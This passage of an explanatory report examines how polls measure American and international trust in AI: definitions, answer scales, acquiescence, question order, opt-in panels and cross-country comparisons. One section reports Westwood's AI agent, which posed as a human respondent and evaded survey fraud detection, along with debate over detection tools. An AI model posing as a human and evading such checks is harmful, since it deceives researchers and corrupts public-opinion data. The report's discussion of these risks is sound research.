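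These images change quickly. Over the study period, human-like metaphors became 34% more common and the average warmth score rose by 41%, while the competence score fell by 8%. Attitudes seem to have become more negative since then. Ipsos' *Americans’ views of generative AI are evolving* reports that, since 2023, more people have chosen negative words for AI, such as "fake" and "soulless", and fewer have chosen "futuristic". When a pollster repeats the same trust question every year, respondents may therefore be picturing something different each time.

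### What a definition changes

Pollsters can tell respondents what they mean by AI, but their definitions differ. Gillespie and colleagues used a definition adapted from the OECD's that covers machine-based systems that produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, which would include a spam filter. The questionnaire for the *AI Trends Wave6 Survey* limits the term to language-based generative systems such as ChatGPT and assistants such as Siri, which leaves out facial recognition and most hiring software. The same question about trust could therefore measure trust in different things in the two surveys.

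A definition also has to change what people think. In *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), the FrameWorks Institute, a non-profit that advises campaigners on communication, reports a pilot study with 250 people. Participants first defined AI and rated nine statements about it, such as that AI can develop a consciousness. After some unrelated questions, each person read one of five definitions, chosen at random, and rated the same statements again. All five described AI as a way of finding patterns in large amounts of data.

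Participants' understanding improved on average, although only 21% said it had changed. The two most effective definitions made people more likely to recognise that AI detects patterns and less likely to think of it as conscious. But everyone in the pilot read a definition, so there was no comparison group, and some of the improvement may have come from seeing the statements twice.

Nobody in the pilot answered a question about trust, so the definition's effect on a trust poll is uncertain. According to FrameWorks Institute, the basic definition led people to reject the idea that AI is always accurate and unbiased, which might lower perceived trustworthiness, but it didn't by itself make them understand that AI can be biased. Adding that AI lacks human awareness calmed fears of a takeover in focus groups, and FrameWorks warns that it could also make AI seem more objective than it is. Either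 effect might raise trust. A definition may therefore influence what people think of AI as well as narrow what they picture.

### Whether people can trust "AI" as a whole

People can give a meaningful answer to a question about something vague. When pollsters ask how the economy is doing, one person thinks of prices, another of jobs and a third of the stock market, but most still have an overall view to report. Respondents could have a similar overall view of AI.

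There is good evidence that people have a general level of trust in AI that extends across different technologies. In the AIMS survey, people who trusted one of the four technologies tended to trust the others. Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how consistently people answer a set of questions, was 0.90 out of a possible 1. Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with any statement, may account for some of this, since all four items began "I trust". But Bullock and colleagues also found that people with more trust in these technologies were less likely to support slowing down AI development, even after allowing for demographic differences and for trust in governments and companies. Acquiescence would have produced the opposite pattern.

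Zhang and Dafoe's survey also supports the idea that people have an overall view of AI. Support for developing AI correlated at 0.61 with support for developing high-level machine intelligence, which would outperform humans at most work. Average support for high-level machine intelligence was only 0.24 points lower on a five-point scale. In a separate experiment, Zhang and Dafoe asked whether AI, robots, or both together needed careful management, and the choice of term made no detectable difference. This is weaker evidence, because 82% of Americans agreed with the statement about AI and robots, and people might say the same about almost any powerful technology.

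A question about "AI" probably measures a general attitude, so pollsters can reasonably use it to gauge the public mood. It is much less useful for predicting how people will feel about a particular system. In the survey by Gillespie and colleagues, trust in AI in general was close to trust in generative AI but 7 points below trust in healthcare AI. Comparisons between age groups or years can also mislead if respondents picture different things. Pollsters who study the economy often ask separately about household finances and the country as a whole, and Second Raven's results are a good reason to do the same for AI.

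### How to check what respondents pictured

Before a poll begins, researchers can hold cognitive interviews, asking perhaps a dozen people from different backgrounds to answer a draft question and explain how they reached their answer. These interviews are good at revealing misunderstandings, but a dozen people are too few to show how common each one is. To measure that, the pollster needs an open follow-up question in the poll itself. Pew's wording, "what is the first type of artificial intelligence (AI) that comes to mind", is a useful model. For a poll about trust, it is better to ask what people had in mind when they answered, since this may not be the first thing they associate with AI.

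A short script could look like this:

1. How much do you trust AI: a great deal, a fair amount, not very much or not at all?
2. What were you thinking of when you answered? Please describe it in a few words.
3. Is that something you have used, something you have heard about, or something you expect in the future?
4. Were you thinking about how it affects you, how it affects society, both, or neither?
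5. Is there another kind of AI that you would trust more or less? Which one?

In a cognitive interview, the researcher would also ask people to restate the first question in their own words and explain why they chose one answer over the next. Interviewers should avoid giving examples, because mentioning ChatGPT would make people more likely to say they had been thinking of it.

The trust question comes first so that the follow-ups can't influence the answers. But people may invent an explanation afterwards, as some of Second Raven's respondents may have done. A pollster can test for order effects by asking a random half of the sample what "AI" brings to mind before asking about trust.

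Two people should then independently sort the written answers into categories, without seeing how much trust each respondent reported. The pollster can publish the size of each category, including "nothing in particular", and the level of trust in each of the larger ones. If 29% of a sample of 1,000 pictured chatbots, the margin of error on that group's trust figure would be about 6 points. For the 8% who pictured robots or science fiction, it would be about 11 points, which is too wide for most purposes.

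Someone who has only a published figure can check the questionnaire for anything that narrows what respondents take "AI" to mean, such as a definition, a list of examples, or a series of questions about chatbots just before the one about trust. They can also check whether the pollster changed any introductory text between surveys, as Pew did in 2026 for its question about awareness of AI. If the poll also asked about particular applications, those figures are usually more useful for a decision about one of them. Otherwise, the accurate way to cite the result is as trust in "AI", with a note that the pollster left respondents to decide what that meant.

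## Question wording and answer scales

Pollsters can ask about the same kind of trust in the same kind of AI and still report very different figures. NORC's and Quinnipiac's figures for trust in information from AI differ by 29 points, and their different answer scales probably explain most of that gap.

### How one public produces 50%, 21% or 70%

NORC asked in November 2025, "In general, how much do you trust the information provided by AI?" In March 2026, the Quinnipiac University Poll asked how much of the time people think they can trust information generated by AI. Both offered four answer choices.

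| Place on the scale | NORC's answer | Share | Quinnipiac's answer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | A lot of trust | 5% | Almost all of the time | 3% |
| Second | Some trust | 45% | Most of the time | 18% |
| Third | Not much trust | 31% | Only some of the time | 49% |
| Lowest | No trust at all | 19% | Hardly ever | 27% |

Both organisations added the top two answers, which gives 50% for NORC and 21% for Quinnipiac. But "some" is the second-highest answer on NORC's scale and the third-highest on Quinnipiac's. Counting "some" as trust in both polls gives 50% for NORC and 70% for Quinnipiac, which makes Quinnipiac's respondents look more trusting. Counting only the highest answer gives 5% and 3%, a difference that chance could explain.

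NORC merged the people who had a lot of trust with those who had some because so few had a lot. It still describes trust in AI's information as "limited", which is fair, since nine in ten of the half who expressed trust said they had only some.

The scales also measure different things, since NORC's is about how strong trust is and Quinnipiac's is about how often trust is justified. Someone who finds a chatbot useful but checks its answers could tell NORC that they have some trust and tell Quinnipiac that they can trust it only some of the time, without changing their mind. Many Americans have reason to answer that way. In *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026), 66% of the 2,519 adults surveyed agreed that AI may give a wrong answer to a factual question. The word "only" in Quinnipiac's third answer also makes a moderate view sound negative.

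The two polls differ in several other ways:

- **Date.** NORC interviewed people on 7–9 November 2025 and Quinnipiac on 19–23 March 2026.
- **Method.** NORC used its own panel, whose members mostly answer online. Quinnipiac's interviewers telephoned people.
- **Introduction.** Quinnipiac first described AI as technology that lets computers do human tasks, such as creating text and images and making decisions.
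- **Earlier questions.** Quinnipiac had just asked people how excited and how concerned they were about AI.
- **Missing answers.** Quinnipiac recorded 4% who did not know or did not answer, while NORC's four answers add up to 100%.

The date is the easiest of these to rule out. Quinnipiac got 22% with the same question in April 2025, seven months before NORC's poll, so trust would have had to more than double in those seven months and then fall back by Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll. About a week after that March poll, YouGov (2026) asked Americans how much they trust AI to provide accurate information. On a scale of strength like NORC's, 10% answered "a great deal" and 37% "a fair amount", for a total of 47%. The scales of strength produced 50% (NORC) and 47% (YouGov), while Quinnipiac's scale of frequency produced 22% and 21%.

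This pattern is good evidence that the answer scale matters, but differences in survey method could also have contributed. Quinnipiac polled by telephone both times, while NORC's and YouGov's respondents mostly or entirely answered online.

### Middle options

A middle option lets people avoid taking a side. Pew Research Center regularly asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally concerned and excited. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) reports that in June 2026, 52% were more concerned, 9% more excited, and 37% chose the middle option.

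That is nearly six concerned people for every excited one, but the ratio depends heavily on the 37% who chose the middle option. If Pew had left that option out and those people had divided evenly, the result would have been about 70% to 28%, or two and a half to one. If they had all leaned towards excitement, it would have been 52% to 46%.

Some researchers leave out the middle option because it encourages satisficing, which means giving a good-enough answer without thinking the question through. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026), a study of AI-assisted writing, gave participants only four answers on remote work for this reason, two in favour and two opposed. This makes sense when a researcher needs to sort everyone into two camps. But many people have mixed feelings about AI, and a poll that forces them to choose makes them look more decided than they are. A pollster can avoid both problems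 by offering the middle option and then asking the people who choose it which way they lean.

The wording of the middle option matters too. NORC asked whether AI will make society better, make it worse, or "not make much difference" over the next 20 years, and only 9% chose the middle option. People who expect AI to do both a lot of good and a lot of harm can choose Pew's middle option but not NORC's.

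Some polls offer "not sure" as a separate option, and many people may choose it. In *American Trends Panel Wave 132* (2023), Pew Research Center asked whether AI was doing more to help or hurt in eight areas, such as health and policing. Between 35% and 49% chose "not sure", depending on the area. When Quinnipiac's interviewers asked in March 2026 whether AI would do more good or more harm in people's daily lives, only 11% gave no opinion. Three years of news about AI may have helped people make up their minds, but Pew's figures may also be higher because it showed respondents a "not sure" option.

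### Agreeing with statements

Many surveys present a statement and ask whether people agree. This format encourages acquiescence. People may agree out of politeness, or because they assume whoever wrote the questionnaire knows best. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) cites survey researcher Jon Krosnick's estimate that the effect is around 10%.

Eom and colleagues' October 2025 survey allows a rough check because the same people rated two opposite statements about using AI in science and technology.

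| AI will make life… | Agree | Neither | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| …better for the average person | 45% | 29% | 26% |
| …worse for the average person | 35% | 30% | 35% |

A poll using only the first statement would have shown optimists outnumbering pessimists by 45% to 26%, while a poll using only the second would have shown an evenly divided public. If the statements were exact opposites and nobody tended to agree with statements regardless of their content, the share who agreed with the first would have matched the share who disagreed with the second. Instead, 45% agreed with the first and 35% disagreed with the second, a gap of about 10 points, which is close to Krosnick's estimate. Averaging the two versions gives 40% who expect life to get better and 30% who expect it to get worse.

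Acquiescence may not account for all of the gap. People can sincerely agree with both statements if they think AI will improve medicine and ruin the job market.

The same problem affects the 2025 Ipsos result that Second Raven tried to explain, because Ipsos asked people to agree or disagree with a favourable statement. If acquiescence were as strong there as in the survey by Eom and colleagues, a balanced pair of statements would have turned the 42% to 41% split into about 37% to 46%. Only a test with the opposite statement could confirm this. A question that avoids the agree-or-disagree format, such as whether AI will make life better or worse, is usually better.

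### One-sided questions

Some questions contain an argument for one of the answers. In April 2023, YouGov (2023) told 20,810 American adults that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for a pause in developing some AI systems, citing "profound risks to society and humanity". It then asked whether they would support a six-month pause, and 69% said they would.

Critics suspected that the introduction had pushed people towards a pause, so YouGov ran a split-ballot experiment. Support for a pause was 58% among people who read no argument, 61% among those who read the original introduction, and 60% among those who read arguments on both sides. The one-sided introduction had apparently made little difference. Support on the original question had also fallen from 69% in the first survey to 61%, so most of the gap between 69% and 58% came from something other than the argument.

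Other arguments might have had more effect. That month, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked 2,444 Americans a similar question that included a counter-argument, and found 51% support. That is 9 points below YouGov's balanced version, but the two polls differed in their samples as well as their arguments.

*Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) describes an experiment that tested arguments about AI's effect on the environment on 2,142 Americans. Positive messages made people more optimistic about that effect, less supportive of regulation and more supportive of subsidies for AI. Most people have probably thought less about AI's environmental effects than about whether AI is dangerous, which may be why the messages changed their views.

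Opinions on regulation seem harder to shift. Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* describes a survey of 2,702 registered voters conducted by the polling firm Change Research in April 2026. A majority preferred stricter rules even when the question warned that the United States might lose its lead to China. This result is more convincing than majority support for regulation in the abstract because the question included the strongest common objection.

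Campaigners sometimes use one-sided questions deliberately, to find out which messages work. ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* (2026) criticises a Blue Rose Research survey on these grounds, noting that the survey's last slide is about which rhetoric "increases support for Democrats". ITIF is a think tank that usually opposes heavy regulation of technology, and its article is itself a political argument, but it is right to distinguish testing messages from measuring opinion. A message test can show how people respond to an argument, but its percentages should not be cited as what people thought before they heard it.

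### Question order and introductions

Earlier questions can affect later answers by bringing certain thoughts to mind. Someone who has just told Quinnipiac's interviewer that they are very concerned about AI may find it awkward to then say they trust information from AI most of the time. Quinnipiac asked everyone the questions in the same order, so its results don't show how much the order affected answers.

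The order of the answers can also matter, since people tend to favour the first options on a screen and the last ones they hear on the telephone. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026) reverses the answer scale for some respondents, so that it runs from "very negative" to "very positive", and asks about confidence in the government and in companies in random order. Pew records the order each person saw, so analysts can check whether it changed the results.

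Pollsters' definitions of AI can also influence attitudes, because two accurate definitions can give respondents different reasons to worry. Eom and colleagues told respondents that some AI can work without human supervision and "can replace humans for many tasks", and that the military and the police can use it. By contrast, *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) describes a survey whose definition stressed current uses and played down futuristic ones. The researchers acknowledge that this may have led respondents to think of more mundane technology and changed their attitudes.

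Pew changed its wording between surveys. In November 2021, it asked about the increased use of "artificial intelligence computer programs" in daily life. From December 2022, it asked about "artificial intelligence (AI)". Pew reports the results as a single trend and notes the change in a footnote.

| Survey | Term | More excited | More concerned | Equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | Artificial intelligence computer programs | 18% | 37% | 45% |
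| December 2022 | Artificial intelligence (AI) | 15% | 38% | 46% |
| July–August 2023 | Artificial intelligence (AI) | 10% | 52% | 36% |

Pew's switch from "computer programs" to "AI" is a poor explanation for why its figures have become so negative. Concern rose by one point in 2022, when the term changed, and by 14 points in 2023, when it stayed the same. "AI" sounds less ordinary than "computer programs", so the switch might have been expected to raise concern, and a real change in opinion could have hidden that effect in 2022.

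### An experiment with the General Social Survey's questions

Mentioning AI can also change how much people trust something other than AI. The General Social Survey, a study of American society, has asked since the 1970s how much confidence people have in those running various institutions. Collins and Jones (2023) adapted these questions in *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Social Trust in American Institutions* to measure how an institution's use of AI affects that confidence.

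Between July 2020 and April 2021, Collins and Jones collected 18,758 answers through Google Surveys. Each question went to a separate random sample. Some people rated how much they trusted the people in charge of American companies "to do what is best for society", on a scale from 1 to 7. Others answered the same question about companies "that use Artificial Intelligence systems". Collins and Jones did the same for police precincts, hospitals and government agencies, with about 730 to 870 people for each version.

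| Institution | Average trust, AI not mentioned | Average trust, AI mentioned | Reported difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police precincts | 4.53 | 3.73 | −0.80 |
| Hospitals | 4.38 | 4.02 | −0.36 |
| Companies | 3.76 | 3.34 | −0.42 |
| Government agencies | 3.05 | 3.24 | +0.20 |

Collins and Jones treat 4 as the boundary between trust and distrust, so mentioning AI moved the police's rating across it. They suggest that mentioning AI slightly raised trust in government agencies because Americans trusted the government even less than they trusted AI.

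The experiment also included other tools, to check whether people were reacting to AI or to any new tool. For companies, smartphone apps lowered trust by 0.23 points, more than half of the fall for AI. Training against unconscious bias lowered it by 0.46 points, slightly more than AI did. For the police, apps made no clear difference, so the large fall seems to be a reaction to AI.

Another possible explanation is that people asked about "police precincts that use AI" may have been judging different precincts, perhaps big-city forces with facial recognition, instead of their local police with new software. The results also predate ChatGPT, so the effect sizes may be out of date. Even so, adding a few words changed average trust by up to 0.8 points on a seven-point scale. Anyone citing low trust in companies that use AI should therefore check how much people trust companies in general.

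### What survives a change of wording

Wording can affect the answers in many ways, but it doesn't fully determine what polls on AI show. The best evidence for this is Roser's comparison, published in November 2026. Roser looked for recent American surveys that used random samples and published their full wording, and included five, from Pew, Gallup with Bentley University, Quinnipiac, the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania, and Ipsos for ABC News and *The Washington Post*. In every one, more people were negative about AI than positive.

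Strong feelings were also mostly negative. In the October 2026 Ipsos survey, 17% of respondents called AI "extremely bad" for society and 2% called it "extremely good".

These organisations used different questions, scales and methods, so a flaw in any one of them can't explain why their results agree. NORC's November 2025 survey, which Roser did not include, also found that more people expected AI to make society worse (54%) than better (37%). In January 2025, Dreksler and colleagues still described the evidence on whether people were more positive or negative as mixed.

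Other polls have found opinion almost evenly split. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) reports that 46% of Americans had a favourable view of AI in early October and 45% an unfavourable one. The table lists this and the other near-even results alongside the negative ones, including an earlier survey reported in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact*.

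| Poll | Question | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, June 2026 | More excited or more concerned | 9% | 52% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, early 2026 | Impact on the US over ten years | 17% | 42% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, March 2026 | More good or more harm in daily life | 34% | 55% |
| NORC, November 2025 | Society better or worse | 37% | 54% |
| Ipsos, 2025 | AI products have more benefits than drawbacks | 42% | 41% |
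| Navigator Research, October 2026 | Favourable or unfavourable view | 46% | 45% |
| Eom and colleagues, October 2025 | Life better or worse for the average person | 45% | 35% |

The bottom three polls used opt-in panels, which Roser excluded, but their questions may matter as much as their samples. Ipsos and Eom et al. used statements that invite agreement, and Ipsos' statement was about products and services, which leads people to think about their own use. Navigator asked the kind of question that pollsters ask about politicians, and a person can like a chatbot while expecting AI to do harm. Navigator's result was less balanced a month earlier, at 42% favourable and 51% unfavourable.

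Eom and colleagues' survey fits least well with the view that Americans are negative about AI however pollsters ask. Its respondents leaned towards "better" on one question, but on another, 49% rated AI as highly risky for society and 26% rated it as highly beneficial. Quinnipiac's March poll had a similar exception in health care, where 45% expected more harm and 43% more good, although a clear majority expected more harm in daily life.

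Broad questions about AI's effects on society therefore consistently get more negative than positive answers from Americans, at least in surveys with random samples. But the ratio of negative to positive answers varies widely, from about one and a half to one in Quinnipiac's and NORC's surveys to nearly six to one in Pew's. A writer who cites a ratio should also give the question and the answer options.

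None of the results in Roser's comparison comes from a trust question, so even their direction doesn't carry over to trust. Half of NORC's respondents had at least some trust in AI's information, although most of the same sample expected AI to make society worse. On whether to trust AI's information, respondents were evenly split in NORC's poll, leaned slightly toward trust in YouGov's (47% to 45%), and mostly distrusted it in Quinnipiac's (21% to 76%).

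### How to run a split-ballot test

To test a wording with a split ballot, a pollster should:

1. Change only one thing. If one half gets a new question and new answers, the test can't show which made the difference.
2. Let a computer assign people to versions. Giving one version to telephone respondents and the other to web respondents would mix up wording and method.
3. Ask both versions at the same point in the questionnaire.
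4. Decide in advance which answers will count as trust.
5. Weight each half separately to match the population, as Pew does.
6. Compare the difference with its margin of error, and publish both results even if they are the same.

The sample needs to be larger than many people expect. For two versions with true results p₁ and p₂, the number of people for each version is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁ × (1 − p₁) + p₂ × (1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

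The 1.96 sets the usual 95% standard for ruling out chance, and the 0.84 gives the test 80% power, so it would detect a real difference of this size four times out of five. To detect a difference between 50% and 55%, the pollster needs about 1,560 people per version, or 3,120 in total. Weighting increases the number needed. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a design effect of 1.67, which would raise it to about 2,600 per version.

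A poll of 1,000 people, split in half, can reliably detect only differences of about 9 points or more, even before weighting. A small test that finds no wording effect may therefore have missed one. YouGov's two versions of the pause question got 58% and 61%, and reliably detecting a 3-point difference would take well over 4,000 people per version. The experiment makes a large effect unlikely but doesn't rule out a small one.

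Researchers can use fewer participants if they measure each person's views twice, because comparing a person's answers before and after removes much of the variation between people. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), participants answered questions about AI, read one of several randomly assigned briefing packets, and then answered again. This design suits tests of definitions and arguments better than tests of answer scales, because people may remember their first answer and try to be consistent.

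A pollster could investigate the gap between NORC and Quinnipiac with a small experiment. If the wording explains all 29 points, about 40 people per version of the question would be enough to detect the effect, and about 640 per version would measure it to within 5 points, again before weighting. Running the test both online and by telephone would separate the effect of the scale from that of the interviewer.

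## Who was asked, and whether countries can be compared

A well-worded question can still produce a misleading figure if the people who answer it are unlike the public. In a probability sample, the pollster draws people at random from the whole population, so each person has a known chance of selection. Pew Research Center sends invitations to randomly chosen home addresses, and Quinnipiac dials random telephone numbers. An opt-in panel is made up of people who signed up for it, often after seeing an online advertisement, and who usually earn small rewards for each survey. Nobody knows how likely any given person was to join, so the usual margin of error doesn't strictly apply.

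Both NORC and Quinnipiac used random samples, so this difference can't explain the gap between their trust figures. It matters a lot for many other polls on AI, including most international ones.

### How opt-in panels go wrong

Roser left opt-in polls out of the comparison of American attitudes because of cases like a December 2023 opt-in poll in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that "the Holocaust is a myth". Pew Research Center's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* reports that when Pew put the same question, in the same format, to its own randomly recruited panel, only 3% of adults under 30 agreed. The opt-in poll also found that 48% of young adults opposed legal abortion, compared with 23% on Pew's panel.

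Pew attributes the difference to bogus respondents, who click through surveys as fast as possible to collect the reward and often claim to be young or Hispanic. In an earlier test, 12% of opt-in respondents under 30 said they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine.

Many bogus respondents say yes to everything, which distorts estimates of rare opinions most. If 3% of young adults agree with a statement, but about 18% of the supposed young adults in a poll agree automatically, the poll will report about 20%. Trust in AI is not rare, so the distortion is proportionally smaller, but it can still matter. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, found that 7% of 11,114 opt-in respondents answered yes to at least 10 of 15 unrelated questions. If 7% of a sample automatically agreed that they trust AI, a true figure of 40% would become 44%.

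Pollsters can remove some of these people. Mercer used trap questions, such as whether respondents had ever visited the International Space Station (10% said they had). Removing everyone who failed at least one trap reduced the share of habitual yes-sayers from 7% to 1%. Checking names against voter records instead raised the share to 12%, because it excluded many honest people who had declined to give their details.

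Pew acknowledges that opt-in polls can do as well as other polls on elections. They may also do reasonably well on trust in AI, since YouGov's opt-in panel and NORC's randomly selected one gave similar figures for how strongly people trust the information AI provides.

### Why the problem may be worse for polls about AI

People who join online panels probably use technology more than the average person. NORC warns that opt-in samples tend to over-represent people who are more opinionated and digitally connected. NORC has an interest in saying so because it runs a competing random panel, but the argument is plausible. EMI, a market research firm, found that ChatGPT use ranged from 26% in one online panel to 55% in another, so at least one of those panels must be far from the national figure.

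If AI users trust AI more than non-users do, a panel with too many users will overstate public trust. Suppose half of the public uses AI, and 60% of users and 25% of non-users trust it. The true level of trust is about 43%, but a panel in which 72% of people use AI would show about 50%.

The National AI Opinion Monitor, led by researchers at Rutgers University, is a careful opt-in survey. Its report *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* says that 72% of its 5,154 respondents in summer 2026 had used at least one major AI tool. On the random panel of Pew Research Center (2026), 51% said in February that they did not use AI chatbots. Rutgers counted anyone who had ever used a tool, while Pew asked only about chatbots, five months earlier, so the gap can't be attributed to opt-in sampling alone.

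A fair test needs the same questions in both kinds of sample. GESIS, a German social science institute, put the same questions about AI use and attitudes to 1,768 people recruited through advertisements on Facebook and Instagram and 800 people recruited from a national random survey. This isolates the effect of recruitment much better than comparing Rutgers with Pew. However, people who click on a Facebook advertisement may differ from the members of a commercial panel, so a pollster could not use the German results to correct an American trust figure.

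### What weighting can and cannot repair

Rutgers used a quota sample, in which the pollster keeps recruiting until it has enough people of each type. The quotas covered gender, age, race, ethnicity and region. The researchers then weighted the answers to match the population on those characteristics and on education, internet use and whether people live in urban, suburban or rural areas. The basic formula is

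weight = share of the population ÷ share of the sample

In the example above, each AI user would count as 50 ÷ 72, or about 0.7 of a person, and each non-user as 50 ÷ 28, or about 1.8 people. This weighting would bring the figure back to 43%.

This works only if the pollster knows the true share. There is no census of AI users, so Rutgers weighted by internet use. That should help, but among people who are online every day, those who enjoy filling in surveys may still be more interested in AI than those who don't. Weighting also assumes that people tell the truth about themselves. Pew Research Center pointed out in a 2022 presentation that some opt-in respondents may not belong to the groups they claim. Giving extra weight to young respondents would then also increase the weight of people who falsely said they were young.

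To test how well weighting works, Pew Research Center weighted three opt-in samples and three random panels on the same 12 variables, including how often people use the internet, and compared the results with known figures, mostly from government statistics. The average error was 5.8 percentage points for the opt-in samples and 2.6 for the random panels. No official statistic exists to check a trust figure against, so an error of that size would go unnoticed.

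### Answers written by AI

Westwood (2025), a political scientist at Dartmouth College, raised a newer concern in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, that the respondent may not be a person. Westwood built an AI agent that completes surveys while posing as a human. It evaded detection 99.8% of the time, according to 404 Media's *A Researcher Made an AI That Completely Breaks the Online Surveys*.

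Survey researchers responded that Westwood had shown what an agent can do, but not that agents are common in real polls. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that completing one survey is much easier than keeping up a convincing account on a panel that tracks devices and past answers. They also object that Westwood withheld the code, which prevents others from checking the result. One of them works for the survey website Prolific, and another used to advise it.

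Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that Prolific then tried to measure the problem with its own detection tool. The tool flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 survey suppliers, but about 16% of 400 responses from a 13th, Amazon's Mechanical Turk. The lead researcher suspects old-fashioned scripts more than modern AI, because the flagged answers were poor, while chatbots that the researchers tested did better than humans on nearly every measure of quality.

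In a trial, the tool caught all 125 surveys completed by AI agents and flagged none of the 124 completed by humans. But the trial did not include Westwood's agent. Research Live's *The right safeguards can protect public opinion polls from AI pollution* reports that Prolific has invited Westwood to run that agent against the tool. Westwood objects that Prolific has a financial stake in the result and has not let outsiders examine the tool. The estimate of under 1% also leaves out any agents that the tool failed to detect.

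*Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (Wang, Mamaev and Leckie, 2026) reports that existing detectors of AI-written text easily caught simple uses of AI, but did little better than chance against agents that imitated a whole person. Combining several behavioural clues worked better. In *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), however, commercial browser agents often identified themselves as AI and declined surveys meant for people.

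If AI wrote 1% of the answers to a poll, it could move a trust figure by at most one percentage point, but if it wrote 16%, the figure could move by up to 16 points. People who use a chatbot to help with their own answers mostly do so for open-ended questions, so chatbot help is a bigger problem for a follow-up asking what "AI" brought to mind than for a multiple-choice question about trust.

Careless and dishonest humans are probably still a larger problem than bots. In *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* (Association for Psychological Science), the researcher Litman describes a global trade in survey accounts and finds that many apparent bots are people abroad with limited English. Pollsters have responded by checking identities and comparing a person's answers over time. The polling firm SSRS runs a random sample alongside an opt-in one to help identify bad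 data.

Some companies sell polls of simulated people instead of real ones. In *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, Smith (2026) found that these polls tend to exaggerate differences between groups and make some opinions look nearly universal. A trust figure from a simulated sample is a model's prediction of public opinion, so writers should not cite it as a poll result.

### Why emerging economies report more trust

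These problems grow when pollsters compare countries, because sample quality varies. Gillespie and colleagues found that 57% of people in emerging economies were willing to trust AI, compared with 39% in advanced ones. They surveyed about 1,000 people in each country through online panels from the firm Dynata. The table gives results for nine of the 47 countries.

| Country | Average trust (1–7) | Average perceived risk (1–5) | Sample with a degree |
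|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 5.3 | 3.2 | 78% |
| India | 5.2 | 3.4 | 87% |
| China | 5.0 | 3.1 | 76% |
| Norway | 4.4 | 3.3 | 61% |
| Brazil | 4.4 | 3.4 | 48% |
| United States | 3.8 | 3.4 | 56% |
| Poland | 3.8 | 3.5 | 45% |
| Germany | 3.5 | 3.4 | 31% |
| Finland | 3.2 | 3.4 | 35% |

The gap may reflect real differences in experience. In emerging economies, 80% of respondents regularly used AI and 50% had some training in it, compared with 58% and 32% in advanced economies. Someone who gets medical or legal information from a chatbot may value it more if a doctor or lawyer is hard to reach. But the figures on use and training come from the same samples, so they can't show that the wider population has had the same experience.

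Those samples are the most obvious weakness. In India, 87% of respondents had a degree, so only about 130 people represented everyone without one. The samples in China, Egypt and Nigeria were also more urban than the population. Since graduates report more trust in AI, the survey probably overstates trust in these countries. The differences between countries remained when Gillespie and colleagues adjusted for age and education, but this adjustment can't make up for the absence of people who never joined an online panel, such as farm workers.

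People in different countries also use answer scales differently. In some countries, respondents tend to agree with statements or choose the ends of the scale, while in others they prefer the middle. Choosing "completely willing" instead of "somewhat willing" raises a country's average but not the percentage willing to trust, because both answers count as trust. If most people in a country lean towards trust but tend to choose the midpoint, that percentage will be lower.

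Average trust in AI is 4.5 out of 7 in emerging economies and 3.8 in advanced ones, while averaging the published country scores gives a perceived risk of about 3.4 out of 5 in both groups. If people in emerging economies tended to give higher answers to everything, they should also have rated AI's risks higher, so this habit is unlikely to explain the whole trust gap. It still could if they actually see less risk and the habit raised their ratings to the level found in advanced economies.

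Translation is harder to check. Gillespie and colleagues had one translator put the questionnaire into each language and another translate it back into English. This catches mistakes but not differences in meaning. The French word "confiance", for example, covers both "trust" and "confidence", and a translator could translate it back as "trust" without anyone noticing that French respondents had understood something broader. The effect is probably modest here, because several of the survey's items are about relying on AI or sharing information with it and don't depend on the word.

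People may also avoid criticising a technology that their government promotes. This could raise scores in China, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, even in an online survey, if respondents doubt that their answers are anonymous. However, Nigeria and India scored higher than China, although people there criticise their governments more openly. Fear is therefore unlikely to be the main reason for the gap between the two groups of economies, though it may affect scores in particular countries.

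An older survey used a different method and also found large differences. Rice and Wu (2025), in *Difference in and Influences on Public Opinion About Artificial Intelligence*, analysed Pew telephone interviews with 32,330 people in 20 economies in 2019 and 2020. Among people who chose one of the two answers, the share who called AI good rather than bad for society ranged from 43% to 85% across economies. So the variation is not limited to Dynata's panels or to questions about willingness. Yet where people lived explained only 5% to 7% of the variation in their answers, which means most disagreement about AI was between people in the same economy.

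### Measurement invariance

Researchers can test whether a set of questions works in the same way in different groups, a property called measurement invariance. The usual model treats each answer as

answer = intercept + loading × trust + error

The loading is how strongly the answer rises with a person's underlying trust, and the intercept is the answer expected at a baseline level of trust. If people in two countries have the same level of trust, but politeness adds half a point to every answer in one of them, that country's intercepts will be half a point higher and it will wrongly appear more trusting.

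Researchers usually test for invariance in three steps:

1. Configural invariance means that the same items group together in each country.
2. Metric invariance means that the loadings are also equal, so researchers can compare how strongly trust is related to something else, such as use.
3. Scalar invariance means that the intercepts are equal too, which makes it safe to compare averages.

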